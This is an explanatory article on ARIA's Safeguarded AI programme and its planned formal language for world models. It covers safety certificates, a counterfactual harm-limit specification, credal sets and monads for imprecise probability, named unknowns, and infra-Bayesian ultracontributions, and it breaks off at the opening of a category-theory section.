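# ARIA's formal language for world models in the Safeguarded AI programme

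## What the language is for and what it must express

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk research. Since 2024 it has been paying mathematicians and software teams to devise a formal language for *world models*, which are mathematical descriptions of the possible states of a system, such as a power grid or an epidemic, and of how those states change. People and AI systems would write the models together. They would use the same language to state what counts as safe behaviour and to store proofs that a given AI controller behaves that way. This work is the core of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

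An obvious alternative was for ARIA to pay people to extend Mathlib towards engineering. Mathlib is the shared library of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and it already holds a large body of formalised mathematics. ARIA gave Lean a smaller role instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that opened the theory work on 11 April 2024, gives Lean 4 as an example of a tool in which applicants might encode the success criteria for their research problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the software, lists a Lean 4 connection among seven proof formats that the system should handle.

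### From world model to certificate

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, sets out the workflow that the language has to serve. Domain experts and AI assistants write a world model and a *specification*, a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. Human reviewers audit every change to both, much as programmers review each other's code. An AI system then searches for a proof that a particular controller meets the specification in the modelled world. It produces a *certificate*, data that a simple program can use to confirm the result without repeating the search.

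For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and see that 8,051 is not prime. The method used to find the factors can be an untrusted black box, because only the multiplication has to be right.

Dalrymple points out that some properties of an AI system can be defined from its inputs and outputs alone, such as whether tiny changes to an image alter the label it gives. But whether a controller leaves a clinic without power depends on cables, batteries and weather, so a proof that it won't has to include a description of them. Dalrymple wants a bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. Testing cannot establish this, because evaluators try only a finite set of prompts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gave the name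 "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches of this kind, which all combine a specification, a world model and a verifier.

The drawback is that a certificate covers only the modelled world. If the engineers forget to model how batteries lose capacity in the cold, the checker will still accept a valid proof, but its conclusion may not hold for real batteries. This is why Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the models, and why domain experts must be able to read the language and programs must be able to reason in it.

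### How the programme divides the work

The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA splits the work into technical areas (TAs). Nora Ammann, who had succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director, renumbered them in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, so "TA2" means machine learning in a document from 2024 but applications in one from late 2026. The two areas that matter most for the language kept their numbers. TA1.1, the theory work, defines the language, and TA1.2, the backend work, implements it in software.

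| Work | Label in 2024–25 | Label since May 2026 | Money ARIA has announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the language | TA1.1 Theory | TA1.1 Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year, an estimated £1.9m for the second |
| Software that implements it | TA1.2 Backend | TA1.2 Infrastructure | £14.2m, shared with TA1.3 |
| Tools for the people who use it | TA1.3 Human-computer interface | TA1.3 Interaction paradigms | Shared with TA1.2 |
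| Collective decisions about acceptable risk | TA2.4, later TA1.4 | TA1.4 Socio-technical integration | – |
| Specialised AI models | TA2 Machine learning | Cancelled | £18m, since moved to TA1 |
| Use in real systems | TA3 Applications | TA2 Applications | £22m for eight cybersecurity projects |

The cancellation in the table dates from November 2025, when ARIA concluded that ordinary frontier models would soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Meanwhile, the theory area grew. ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards there, and its *Safeguarded AI* project list now has 22 entries, some of them closed.

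### What the April 2024 call asked for

ARIA set out its requirements as a list of "desiderata", some worded more strongly than others. World models *should* combine several kinds of uncertainty and be composable, and the language *should* support version control. ARIA says only that the language *could* support most of the other items, including certificates and large neural networks. ARIA may not have chosen these verbs carefully, but the "should" items are plausibly the core requirements.

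The list opens with the kinds of system that the language must describe. A clinic with a backup battery involves all the main kinds. A *differential equation* describes how the battery's charge falls smoothly. Mains power fails and returns at random, which suits a *Markov process*, where the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Switching from mains to battery replaces one set of equations with another, and a model that combines smooth change with jumps like this is a *hybrid system*. Repair crews and spare parts fit a *Petri net*, in which tokens move between places when the conditions for a move are met. A forecast of the clinic's demand might be a *probabilistic program*, which makes random choices and so defines a distribution over its outputs.

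ARIA goes much further and includes partial differential equations with random terms, games among many players, and large language models represented as probabilistic programs. It asks for a language that can express "many, if not all" of these.

Dalrymple wants to put almost no limit on what the states may look like. Many verification tools need a finite set of states, or at least a fixed number of coordinates. Dalrymple asks only that the state space be *σ-compact*, which means that it is a countable union of compact spaces. When points have finitely many coordinates, the compact sets are those that are closed and bounded. For example, the possible charges of a battery, from 0 to 100 per cent inclusive, form a compact set. The number line is unbounded, so it is not compact, but it is σ-compact because the compact intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2, from −3 to 3 and so on together cover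 it.

This suits the style of proof Dalrymple has in mind, where induction and case analysis reduce an unbounded space to finitely many claims about compact pieces, and a separate certificate settles each claim. However, the condition can fail in infinite dimensions. For example, a temperature profile along a cable has infinitely many degrees of freedom, and the space of all square-integrable profiles is not σ-compact under the usual notion of distance, although it is under a coarser notion of closeness (the weak topology). Anyone who models heat or fluids would have to choose the topology with that in mind.

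A single model must be able to express three kinds of uncertainty. *Stochasticity* is ordinary chance, with probabilities, such as a cell in the clinic failing at a known rate. *Nondeterminism* is uncertainty about which of several things happens, with no probabilities attached. For example, nobody may have a defensible probability for the grid operator's decision to cut off the district. *Partiality* is the possibility that a process gives no result, because it never ends, like a control program that hangs, or because its conditions contradict each other. ARIA names credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as an elegant baseline for combining stochasticity with nondeterminism.

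Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) adds that the language should keep nondeterminism because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural idea of "uniform" from which to build one. If modellers always had to supply a distribution, they would sometimes have to make one up, and every certificate based on that model would then depend on the made-up distribution.

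The language must also let users combine models, including models of different kinds. A system may have modes, such as mains on and mains off, with rules for switching between them. Two systems may run side by side and have to match at a boundary, as a battery and its inverter must have the same voltage at the terminals. The output of one model may set the parameters of another, as a weather model would for a model of the clinic's heating load.

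A detailed model is often too large to prove anything about, so engineers work with a smaller one. ARIA would like the language to be able to state and verify the relations between the two models that justify this substitution. Under *exact simulation*, one model can match every step of the other. Under *sound abstraction*, the smaller model allows everything the detailed one can do and perhaps more, so a proof that nothing bad happens in the smaller model also holds for the detailed one. *Approximation* bounds how far the two models' behaviours differ, and the proof then needs a margin. For example, if the probability of harm in the smaller model is at most 0.00005, and the difference between the models can change it by at most 0.00003, then the probability of harm in the detailed model is at most 0.00008.

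What sort of claim would a certificate support? Dalrymple gives the typical form:

$$\forall\theta\in\Theta,\quad P\Big(B\big(x(t_1(\theta)),\theta\big)\;\Big|\;A\big(x(t_0(\theta)),\theta\big)\Big)\in[\,l(\theta),u(\theta)\,]$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$, and $\theta$ ranges over the circumstances in which the claim must hold. For each $\theta$, if condition $A$ is true at time $t_0$, the probability that condition $B$ is true at time $t_1$ lies between $l$ and $u$. For example, at every outside temperature from −10 to 30 degrees, if the battery is at least half full when the mains fails, the probability that the lights are still on four hours later lies between 0.999 and 1.

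In the call, ARIA described the target as linear inequalities between probabilities at different times, combined with "and" and "or". The conditional claim $P(B\mid A)\ge 0.999$ fits this form because, when $P(A)>0$, it is equivalent to $P(A\text{ and }B)\ge 0.999\cdot P(A)$, which is linear in the two probabilities.

ARIA hoped for at least two kinds of certificate, with room for more. Its candidates include the output of SMT solvers (programs that decide logical formulas containing arithmetic), branch-and-bound trees that split a problem into ever smaller cases, and neural networks that serve as certificates.

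The controllers may be neural networks too. The call mentions one with $10^8$ parameters, which the language should store efficiently "without abstracting it as a black box". Many common networks compute a function that is affine (a linear map plus a constant) within each of many regions of its input, and ARIA wants that structure to stay available for reasoning. A hundred million parameters is a reasonable size for a controller of one particular installation, though GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 1,750 times as many. ARIA also wants the language to cover controllers that combine several parts, such as a *simplex architecture*, in which a capable but unproven controller proposes actions and a simpler backup takes over as soon as a check fails.

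Version control is the last item and perhaps the hardest. A small change to a component should lead to a small change in the whole model, and ARIA wants the certificates to need only small changes as well. Often that will be the case, but if the clinic buys a slightly worse battery, the old bound may loosen a little, or the controller may stop being safe, and then no patch can make the certificate valid.

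The intended product is a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA wrote that it cared more about how briefly the language can describe a system than about how much computation it takes to use the description. It did not set a threshold the definition must meet. It told applicants that numerical measures did not drive the theory work, and that each team need only take on a problem that might plausibly prove critical. This is a sensible way to start research on foundations, but it leaves open how much of the list a finished language would have to satisfy.

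### A limit on the harm that the AI causes

The best test of these requirements is the sample specification that Dalrymple gives in the thesis:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\;\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{AIController})(\omega)\big)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big)<10^{-4}$$

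The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The world model has a gap, $S$, where the controller goes. The symbol $\omega$ stands for one complete set of values for everything unknown, including when the mains fails, how cold the night is and who is on a ventilator. With both $S$ and $\omega$ fixed, the model produces a single history. The formula compares two histories with the same $\omega$, one with the AI controller in the gap and one with a controller that does nothing. The bracket is true if some person $v$ in the population $V$ is harmed in the first history but not in the second. Averaging the bracket over all $\omega$ gives a probability, which must stay below one in ten thousand.

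Suppose, using invented figures, that one patient at the clinic is at risk and we draw $\omega$ a million times. In 50 draws, the AI runs the battery down to save money just before an outage, and the patient comes to harm that a full battery would have prevented. In another 300, the outage outlasts any battery, so the patient comes to harm whatever the AI does. In 2,000, the AI's careful charging saves the patient. Only the 50 count, so the probability is $5\times10^{-5}$ and the controller passes, even though the patient comes to harm in 350 draws. If the 50 were 150, the controller would fail despite the 2,000 rescues, because the specification limits the harm the AI causes and doesn't weigh that harm against the benefits.

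The same figures show why the rule requires a modelling language that can express more than probabilities. Suppose the model gave only the overall frequency of harm under each policy, here 350 per million with the AI and 2,300 per million without it. The draws that end in harm with the AI might all end in harm without it too, or none of them might, so the harm that the AI causes could be anything from 0 to 350 per million. The limit is 100, so nobody could tell whether the controller passes. The model also needs causal structure, so that it can represent what would have happened *in the same circumstances* under a different policy. This is consistent with ARIA's decision to discourage applicants whose methods are hard to combine with causal modelling.

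Users of the formula must also make several decisions themselves. "Do nothing" might mean that the battery stays full, or that the clinic's old automatic switch stays in charge, and the choice can change the verdict. The limit applies to one run of the model, so the length of the run matters. A risk of $10^{-4}$ per day comes to about 3.6 per cent over a year if the days are independent. A harm to one person counts the same as a harm to a thousand. The formula averages over a single distribution $\Omega$, but a model with nondeterminism has a class of distributions, and ARIA's standard is that the bound must hold for every model in the class.

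Dalrymple expected modellers to define "Harmed" in the modelling language itself, and to express the counterfactual comparison and the probability bound in an extension of that language. In the revised thesis, the extension also had to cover worst-case choices and calculations of regret, and Dalrymple referred readers to work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern on quantifying harm. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still gives a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of what a specification should be able to express.

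### Why ARIA wants something new

Engineers already have languages, such as Modelica and DTDL, for *digital twins*, computer models that mirror a real installation. OpenSCALING (2026), a project that is extending Modelica, describes it as an open, object-oriented language for models based on differential, algebraic and discrete equations. DTDL, from Microsoft, describes what data a device reports and how devices relate to one another. In *Programme Discussion Report*, a summary of a March 2024 meeting, Dalrymple (2024) judged both languages inadequate to express or version-control probabilistic models, let alone proofs about neural controllers.

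The judgement looks fair on those descriptions, since neither language was built around probability distributions or proofs. But it is a single sentence with no test case, and the two languages are rather easy to fault. PRISM, a long-established tool for checking probabilistic systems, already computes bounds on probabilities for models that mix chance with nondeterminism. A comparison with PRISM or Lean would have been more informative.

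Ammann argues more broadly that building the programme on any one of the many existing modelling languages would limit its applications too early. The clinic example supports this. A Markov chain with finitely many states can represent the battery's charge only if the charge is rounded, and an ordinary differential equation cannot represent random outages. The argument seems right as a case against adopting one existing formalism, but it is much weaker against a general logic. Lean does not commit its users to any style of modelling, and they can define Markov chains and differential equations in it side by side. The argument therefore does not settle whether ARIA needed a new language or a new library.

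ARIA wants a *meta-ontology* rather than a fixed formalism. An ontology lists the kinds of thing in the world, such as batteries, cables and patients, and their possible relations. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people can write many such lists and models; Dalrymple's examples are the Semantic Web and the theory of ordinary differential equations. The thesis cites *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, in support. Sutton argued that, as computing power grows, general methods repeatedly outperform systems into which AI researchers have built their own knowledge. Dalrymple therefore reasons that nobody should hard-code the contents of the world into the language.

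The appeal to Sutton supports that much, but not the choice of any particular framework. His general methods, search and learning, are ways of discovering things, while a modelling language only gives the AI assistants a way to write down what they discover. Sutton was also not concerned with models that human auditors must be able to read. That requirement constrains ARIA's language from the beginning, and it is probably the best reason to make the language more specialised than a general logic.

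ARIA wrote in 2024 that "in the best case" its approach to uncertain knowledge could have an impact similar to that of the relational model of databases. Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed this model in 1970. Databases would hold all data as relations, in effect tables, and users would query them through a small set of operations that turn tables into other tables. SQL, the standard query language, grew out of this proposal. Ammann repeats the comparison in 2026 as the work's "most ambitious form", now with AI agents as the heaviest users.

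ARIA presents this as a hope. Codd's paper already contained the one structure and the operations on it. ARIA expects to find its equivalent in category theory, the mathematics of how structures compose, but Dalrymple calls this a "conviction" and Ammann calls it a "bet". The first commercial SQL database went on sale in 1979, nine years after Codd's paper, while ARIA's programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. AI agents may well shorten the programming, but the language must be defined before they can implement it.

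## Representing uncertainty with sets of probability distributions

Nearly every claim that ARIA wants to certify is a bound on a probability, so the language's designers have to decide early what such a bound means. In the summary of the March 2024 meeting, Dalrymple describes "imprecise reachability probabilities", which are ranges for the probability that a system ends up in a given state, as the most critical feature to model. It is hard to find rules for combining these ranges with ordinary chance.

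### Why one distribution is not enough

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on green, and also rather on red than on blue. No single probability distribution justifies both preferences. Red has a probability of 1/3, so green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but together they must add up to 2/3. Daniel Ellsberg published this puzzle in 1961. Liell-Cock and Staton, Oxford computer scientists whose work ARIA supports, start from it in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026).

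One response is to treat all the unknown possibilities as equally likely, but the resulting probabilities depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that grid repairs take between one and four hours. If every duration is equally likely, a repair takes at most two hours with probability 1/3. If every repair *rate* is equally likely, from a quarter of a repair per hour up to one, the probability is 2/3, and the evidence does not favour either description.

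Dalrymple makes a similar point about maximum entropy, a popular method for choosing the least informative distribution. The method measures information relative to a reference distribution, which someone has to choose first. Dalrymple calls it a common mistake to take that reference for granted, even when there are only two outcomes. In the same footnote, Dalrymple proposes another rule that does produce a single distribution, but it needs a measure of distance between outcomes, which Dalrymple takes from a utility function. With several outcomes, the answer can therefore depend on what the modeller cares about, which is a problem for a safety bound that should depend on the grid.

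### Credal sets and the clinic's numbers

The alternative is to keep every distribution that the evidence allows. *Regularized e-processes* (2024), a statistics paper, follows earlier literature in defining a *credal set* as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so with finitely many outcomes it always contains a worst-case distribution. When there are two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, as in an urn example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

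The *lower probability* of an event $E$ is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set $K$ gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(E)=\min_{p\in K}p(E),\qquad \overline{P}(E)=\max_{p\in K}p(E)$$

Lower and upper expected values work in the same way.

Suppose the clinic's grid power fails in any given hour with a probability in [0.01, 0.03], and its backup battery fails to start with a probability in [0.02, 0.05]. Neither interval implies that values in the middle are more likely than values at the ends. The bounds on the probability that both fail also depend on how the model joins the two components, since one storm might damage both.

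For the grid alone, suppose that an hour in which the grid fails costs the clinic £1,000 and any other hour costs nothing. If the failure probability is $p$, the expected cost is £1,000 × $p$ an hour. Since $p$ lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the lower expected cost is £10 and the upper one is £30. If an insurer offers to cover the loss for £20 an hour, a manager who uses the midpoint, 0.02, will be indifferent, because the expected cost is also £20. A manager who plans for the worst case will accept, because £20 is less than £30. The credal set alone doesn't settle the decision, because the expected cost depends on the exact value of $p$, which nobody knows.

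Expected values are linear in the probabilities, so their extremes occur at corners of the set. Ellsberg's urn has two corners, one where all 60 unknown balls are green and one where all 60 are blue. The urn also shows why a language should store the whole set and not just an interval for each event. Green and blue each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. Those two intervals alone would allow the probability of "green or blue" to be anything from 0 to 1, but it is exactly 2/3 because 60 of the 90 balls are green or blue.

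ARIA's *Clarification questions*, a page of answers for applicants, combines chance with partiality by using a *subprobability distribution*, whose weights may add up to less than 1. For example, a switching program might connect the battery with probability 0.97, report a fault with probability 0.02 and otherwise hang. The weights add up to 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the probability of getting no result.

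### Chaining uncertain steps

A model usually has many uncertain steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a storm arrives with probability 0.2, and the grid fails with probability 0.05 in a storm and 0.01 otherwise. The overall probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.018.

A *monad* is a general rule for this kind of chaining, and it has two parts. The first turns a definite value into a trivially uncertain one, such as a distribution with all its weight on "storm". The second flattens uncertainty about uncertainty into a single layer, as the sum above does. The parts must obey laws ensuring that a trivial step changes nothing and that grouping the steps of a long chain differently gives the same result. If a language has a monad for its kind of uncertainty, its users can build long models from short steps without inventing a new rule each time.

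Credal sets have a monad too. For each distribution that the first step allows, one allowed next-step distribution is chosen for each outcome, and these are mixed using the outcomes' probabilities as weights. The result is the set of all mixtures that can be formed this way. If a storm has probability 0.2, and the grid fails with probability 0.03 to 0.07 in a storm and 0.005 to 0.02 otherwise, the overall probability of failure ranges from 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01 to 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.03. The clinic's interval could arise in this way.

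In *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020) investigate how to add the possibility of no result to this monad. They describe each version by the equations it satisfies. They write $x\oplus y$ for an unknown choice between two processes, $x+_p y$ for a random choice that picks $x$ with probability $p$, and $\star$ for no result. One version satisfies the "black-hole" equation $x+_p\star=\star$, which makes a process with any chance of no result equivalent to one that never gives a result. A switching program that hangs once in a million runs would then be equivalent to one that always hangs.

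The black-hole equation also makes it impossible to measure how far apart two models are. A mixture of 99.9 per cent $x$ and 0.1 per cent $\star$ should be within 0.001 of $x$. The equation makes this mixture equal to $\star$, so $x$ would be within 0.001 of $\star$. The same argument works however small the share of $\star$ is, so every process would be at distance zero from $\star$, and therefore from every other process.

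Mio and colleagues therefore built another monad, $\mathcal{C}^{\downarrow}$, which drops the black-hole equation but keeps $x\oplus\star=x$. This monad supports distances, which ARIA needs for engineers to replace detailed models with approximations. For example, if storms have probability 0.2 and a simplified model of the grid is off by at most 0.01 in storms and 0.002 otherwise, the overall error is at most 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0036. If nobody knows the probability of a storm, the error is at most the larger of the two bounds, 0.01.

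Dalrymple lists $\mathcal{C}^{\downarrow}$ among three candidates for the language, but it has a drawback for safety work. If one of its sets contains a subprobability distribution, the set also contains every distribution with smaller weights, including the one whose weights are all zero. The lower probability of every event is therefore zero, and only upper bounds are informative. Dalrymple's typical claim, however, has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Worse, a controller that always hangs satisfies any upper bound on harm, since it gives no weight to any outcome. Modellers can avoid this problem by treating "the controller is not responding" as an ordinary state of the clinic, in which patients can come to harm, and proving an upper bound on the probability of "the lights are off or the controller is not responding".

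### Why the order of two steps matters

Suppose someone calls heads or tails, and nobody knows how they choose. If they call before a fair coin is tossed, the call matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2, because either call has an even chance of being right. If they call after the toss, they may have seen the coin and could always match it or never match it, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

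In the monad of convex sets, which answer a modeller gets depends on the order of the two steps, even though neither step uses the other's result. When the coin comes first, the rule allows a separate distribution for each side of the coin, so the unknown choice can depend on the toss. Mathematicians say that the monad is not *commutative*. The problem appears only when a model combines chance with unknown choices. Two independent coin tosses give the same result in either order, and so do two independent unknown choices. The problem is also easy to miss. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) point out that their result apparently contradicts a lemma in a 2008 paper.

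This is a serious defect in a modelling language. Engineers draw systems as boxes joined by wires, and the drawing doesn't give an order for two boxes that no wire connects, so the same drawing would have two meanings. If one team models the weather and another models a possible manufacturing fault in the battery, the bounds for the clinic would depend on whose file the software reads first. If it reads the weather file first, the model would allow the probability of a manufacturing fault to depend on whether a storm later occurs.

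Sometimes a modeller wants a choice to depend on earlier events. An attacker who cuts a cable, for example, may well wait for a storm. Tools for *Markov decision processes*, which mix chance with choices, normally let each choice depend on everything that has happened so far. A modeller needs a way to specify whether a choice can depend on earlier events, without relying on the order of the lines.

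### Giving each unknown a name

Liell-Cock and Staton show that a language can't simply declare that order doesn't matter. They require a few rules that programmers take for granted: two steps that don't use each other's results can be swapped, a step whose result is never used can be deleted, and a step that occurs in both branches of an if-statement can be moved in front of it.

Suppose a program has one unknown yes-or-no choice and one fair coin. If the choice is "yes", the outcome is red. If it is "no", the outcome is green on heads and blue on tails. The possible distributions, called the credal set, form a line from certain red to an even split between green and blue. A second program has a separate unknown choice for each side of the coin. It also allows an even split between red and green, or between red and blue, so its credal set is a four-sided region that contains the line.

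The usual rules turn one program into the other by moving the unknown choice after the toss, copying it into both branches, renaming one copy, and moving both copies back to the front. Each step looks harmless, but together they turn one unknown into two. Any language that obeys all the rules must therefore give the two programs the same meaning, even though their credal sets differ.

If the language also treats "a or b" as the same unknown choice as "b or a", the result is even worse:

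$$t\oplus u=(t\oplus u)+_{1/2}(u\oplus t)=(t+_{1/2}u)\oplus(u+_{1/2}t)=t+_{1/2}u$$

The first equality holds because using a coin to pick between two copies of the same unknown choice changes nothing. The second swaps the order of the coin toss and the choice. Both options are now the same fair coin toss, so the unknown choice can be removed. A language with all these rules would therefore treat an unknown choice as a fair coin toss, which is the assumption that credal sets were meant to avoid.

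Liell-Cock and Staton solve the problem by giving each unknown choice a name. Participants in ARIA's first workshop, in December 2023, had already asked whether variable names might help. With a set $A$ of names, the meaning of an uncertain result in $X$ is a function

$$2^A\to D(X)$$

where $2^A$ contains every way of answering yes or no to the named unknowns, and $D(X)$ contains the ordinary probability distributions on $X$. In effect, the model is a table with one row for each setting of the unknowns and an ordinary distribution in each row. Averaging the rows with every possible set of weights gives the credal set.

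If the caller's choice has a single name, the table has two rows, "heads" and "tails". The call matches the coin with probability 1/2 in both, whichever step comes first. A modeller who wants a caller who can see the coin uses two names, one for each side of the coin, and gets four rows:

| Call if the coin shows heads | Call if the coin shows tails | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2 |
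| Tails | Tails | 1/2 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |

Averages of these rows cover every value from 0 to 1. The two situations are now written differently, and all the usual rules hold in both, up to a renaming. The clinic's grid needs one name, for an unknown choice between a coin that fails with probability 0.01 and one that fails with probability 0.03.

Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that the bounds from chaining named steps are never wider than those from the monad without names, and are sometimes narrower. The narrower bounds rely on the assumption that an unknown with a single name does not depend on random outcomes, and the modeller has to make sure this holds. If an attacker watches the weather and the model has only one name for the attack, the bounds will be too narrow and a certificate may be wrong. The same is true if the model uses one unknown for two batteries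 that differ. Using too many names only makes the bounds wider, so separate names are the safer default.

### What the names cost

The names are part of a model's meaning, so two models can have the same credal set and still count as different. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this is unavoidable, because any further equation between models would either equate models with different credal sets or break one of the rules. Software that compares two versions of a model would have to recognise when only the names have changed.

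If two teams both call an unknown "storm", the language also needs a way to determine whether they mean the same storm. Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 implementation, a library of about 1,200 lines in the programming language Haskell, rejects such a name clash before the program runs, and the user then adds a tag to distinguish the two. This is probably little work for an AI assistant, but it gives human auditors one more thing to check. The check is important because the names determine which unknowns the model treats as the same.

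The theory is also far from covering ARIA's list. It deals with finitely many outcomes and unknowns, while a battery's charge is continuous. A model that runs forever and gains a new unknown every hour needs a more general kind of convex set, which the 2024 paper leaves open. The theory also lacks partiality. The rule that a step can be deleted if its result is unused is false for a step that may hang, because deleting it also removes the possibility of hanging. The workshop participants had asked for a commutative treatment of chance, nondeterminism and partiality together, but the names provide it only for the first two.

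Some users will not want to name each unknown choice. noDice, a 2026 extension of the probabilistic programming language Dice, leaves these choices unnamed and comes with fast algorithms. Liell-Cock and Staton object that its users cannot freely reorder steps. This matters more for a shared library of models, which ARIA wants, than for one person writing a short program.

### Ultracontributions

AI safety researchers arrived at nearly the same sets in a different way. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel present a decision theory for an AI agent that is part of the physical world it reasons about. The agent's hypotheses cover physical states and the results of computations. A construction called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out.

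This requires a way to represent uncertainty without assigning probabilities. If each hypothesis were a single distribution, the transform would count almost every program as running. In *infra-Bayesianism*, the wider theory, a hypothesis is therefore a convex set of distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. The sets that matter for ARIA are called "homogeneous ultracontributions". They are closed, convex sets of subprobability distributions which, like those of Mio and colleagues, contain every distribution with smaller weights than one already in the set.

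Dalrymple noticed the match and describes the two discoveries as independent. The sets differ slightly. Mio and colleagues use sets with finitely many corners, in which each distribution gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, while Dalrymple describes the infra-Bayesian sets only as topologically closed. Dalrymple asked whether compact sets might unify the two.

The agreement is some evidence that the structure is natural, since one group wanted equations for programs and the other a theory of agents. But both began with chance, worst cases and missing results, and convex sets are a fairly obvious way to combine these. The agreement also doesn't help with the order of steps, because neither monad is commutative. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case, which is what infra-Bayesian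 agents are designed for, so it is not evidence that they do better on average.

### Wide bounds, slow computation and disputed updates

Engineers may find the bounds too wide to use. In an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a robot tries to cross a road in two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that it gets across is between 0.36 and 0.81, so the width of the interval grows from 0.3 to 0.45 after two steps.

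The usual reply is that a wide bound reflects real ignorance, which a single number would hide. Bounds also don't widen when the unknown doesn't affect the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two that has no prize behind it. If the contestant picked the right door, the host can open either of the others. Liell-Cock and Staton model how the host chooses as unknown, and the probability of winning by switching is still exactly 2/3.

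The reply is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem of certification. If the limit on harm is 0.0001 and the bounds run from 0.00005 to 0.0002, the upper bound exceeds the limit, so the clinic has to collect more data or buy a better battery. There will also be pressure to narrow the intervals until the proof succeeds. Auditors should ask where each interval's endpoints come from, because an invented interval is not much better than an invented distribution.

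Exact bounds are also difficult to compute, because the calculation has to try every setting of the unknowns. With $k$ unknowns there are $2^k$ settings, so a model with a new unknown for each hour of a day has nearly 17 million. In general, finding exact bounds is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known fast method. Part of this difficulty would remain without credal sets, because exact calculation with ordinary probabilities is also #P-hard in general.

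Liell-Cock and Staton offer two methods that take less computation. One carries intervals through the calculation in a single pass. Its bounds always contain the true ones but can be much too wide. In the program with one unknown choice, suppose that green wins £10, blue loses £10 and red pays nothing. Green and blue are always equally likely, so the expected value is exactly zero, but the method doesn't account for this and returns a range from −£5 to £5. The other method searches for the worst setting by following the slope of the expected value. It can miss the true worst case. In a test that kept adding colours to Ellsberg's urn, it was accurate only up to nine colours.

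The interval method is more useful for certificates. If its loose bound is already below the limit, the engineers can stop. The slope method gives only a candidate for the worst case, and a certificate requires proof that no other setting is worse. This is sometimes easy to prove. For example, the clinic's expected cost rises with the probability of failure, so calculating the cost at 0.03 gives the upper bound. An AI system could look for shortcuts like this, and a checker could confirm them without trying every setting.

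The hardest dispute is over how to learn from evidence. Liell-Cock and Staton update each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule and discard those that gave the evidence probability zero. In their example, a family has one human child, equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and one child adopted from another planet, whose probability of being a boy is unknown. The evidence is that at least one child is a boy, and the question is how likely it is that both are. The probability is 1/2 if the alien child is a boy and 0 if it is a girl, so the answer is the interval from 0 to 1/2. A rival rule keeps only the distributions that made the evidence most likely. The evidence was certain if the alien child is a boy and had probability 1/2 otherwise, so this rule gives exactly 1/2.

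Updating each distribution separately can have the odd result of making a probability less precise. In the coin example with a single name, heads has a probability of exactly 1/2. Someone then reports that the call matched the coin. The coin must show heads if the call was heads and tails if the call was tails, so the probability of heads now lies anywhere from 0 to 1. A report that the call did *not* match has the same effect. The listener therefore knows in advance that either report will make the probability less precise, which statisticians call *dilation*. The rival rule doesn't help, because a match was equally likely under both calls.

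The dispute matters less for ARIA's certificates, because a claim such as "if the battery is at least half full, the lights stay on with probability at least 0.999" has to hold for every distribution in the set, which already amounts to updating each one separately. The choice of rule matters more once the clinic is running and its engineers want to use a year of outage records to narrow the interval [0.01, 0.03]. Ammann still requires the language to handle both ordinary probabilities and unknowns that have no probabilities assigned, so the engineers will need an update rule, and it should be written into the model where auditors can see it.

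## Building large models from smaller ones with category theory

A model of the clinic needs a grid, a battery, a switch and the weather, and a different team may write each part before someone joins them into a single model. ARIA expects category theory to provide the rules for joining them. *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018), an introduction to the subject, identifies two themes that keep appearing in its applications. One is *compositionality*, where the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they connect. The other is *functorial semantics*, a method for giving a notation this kind of meaning.

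### Boxes and wires

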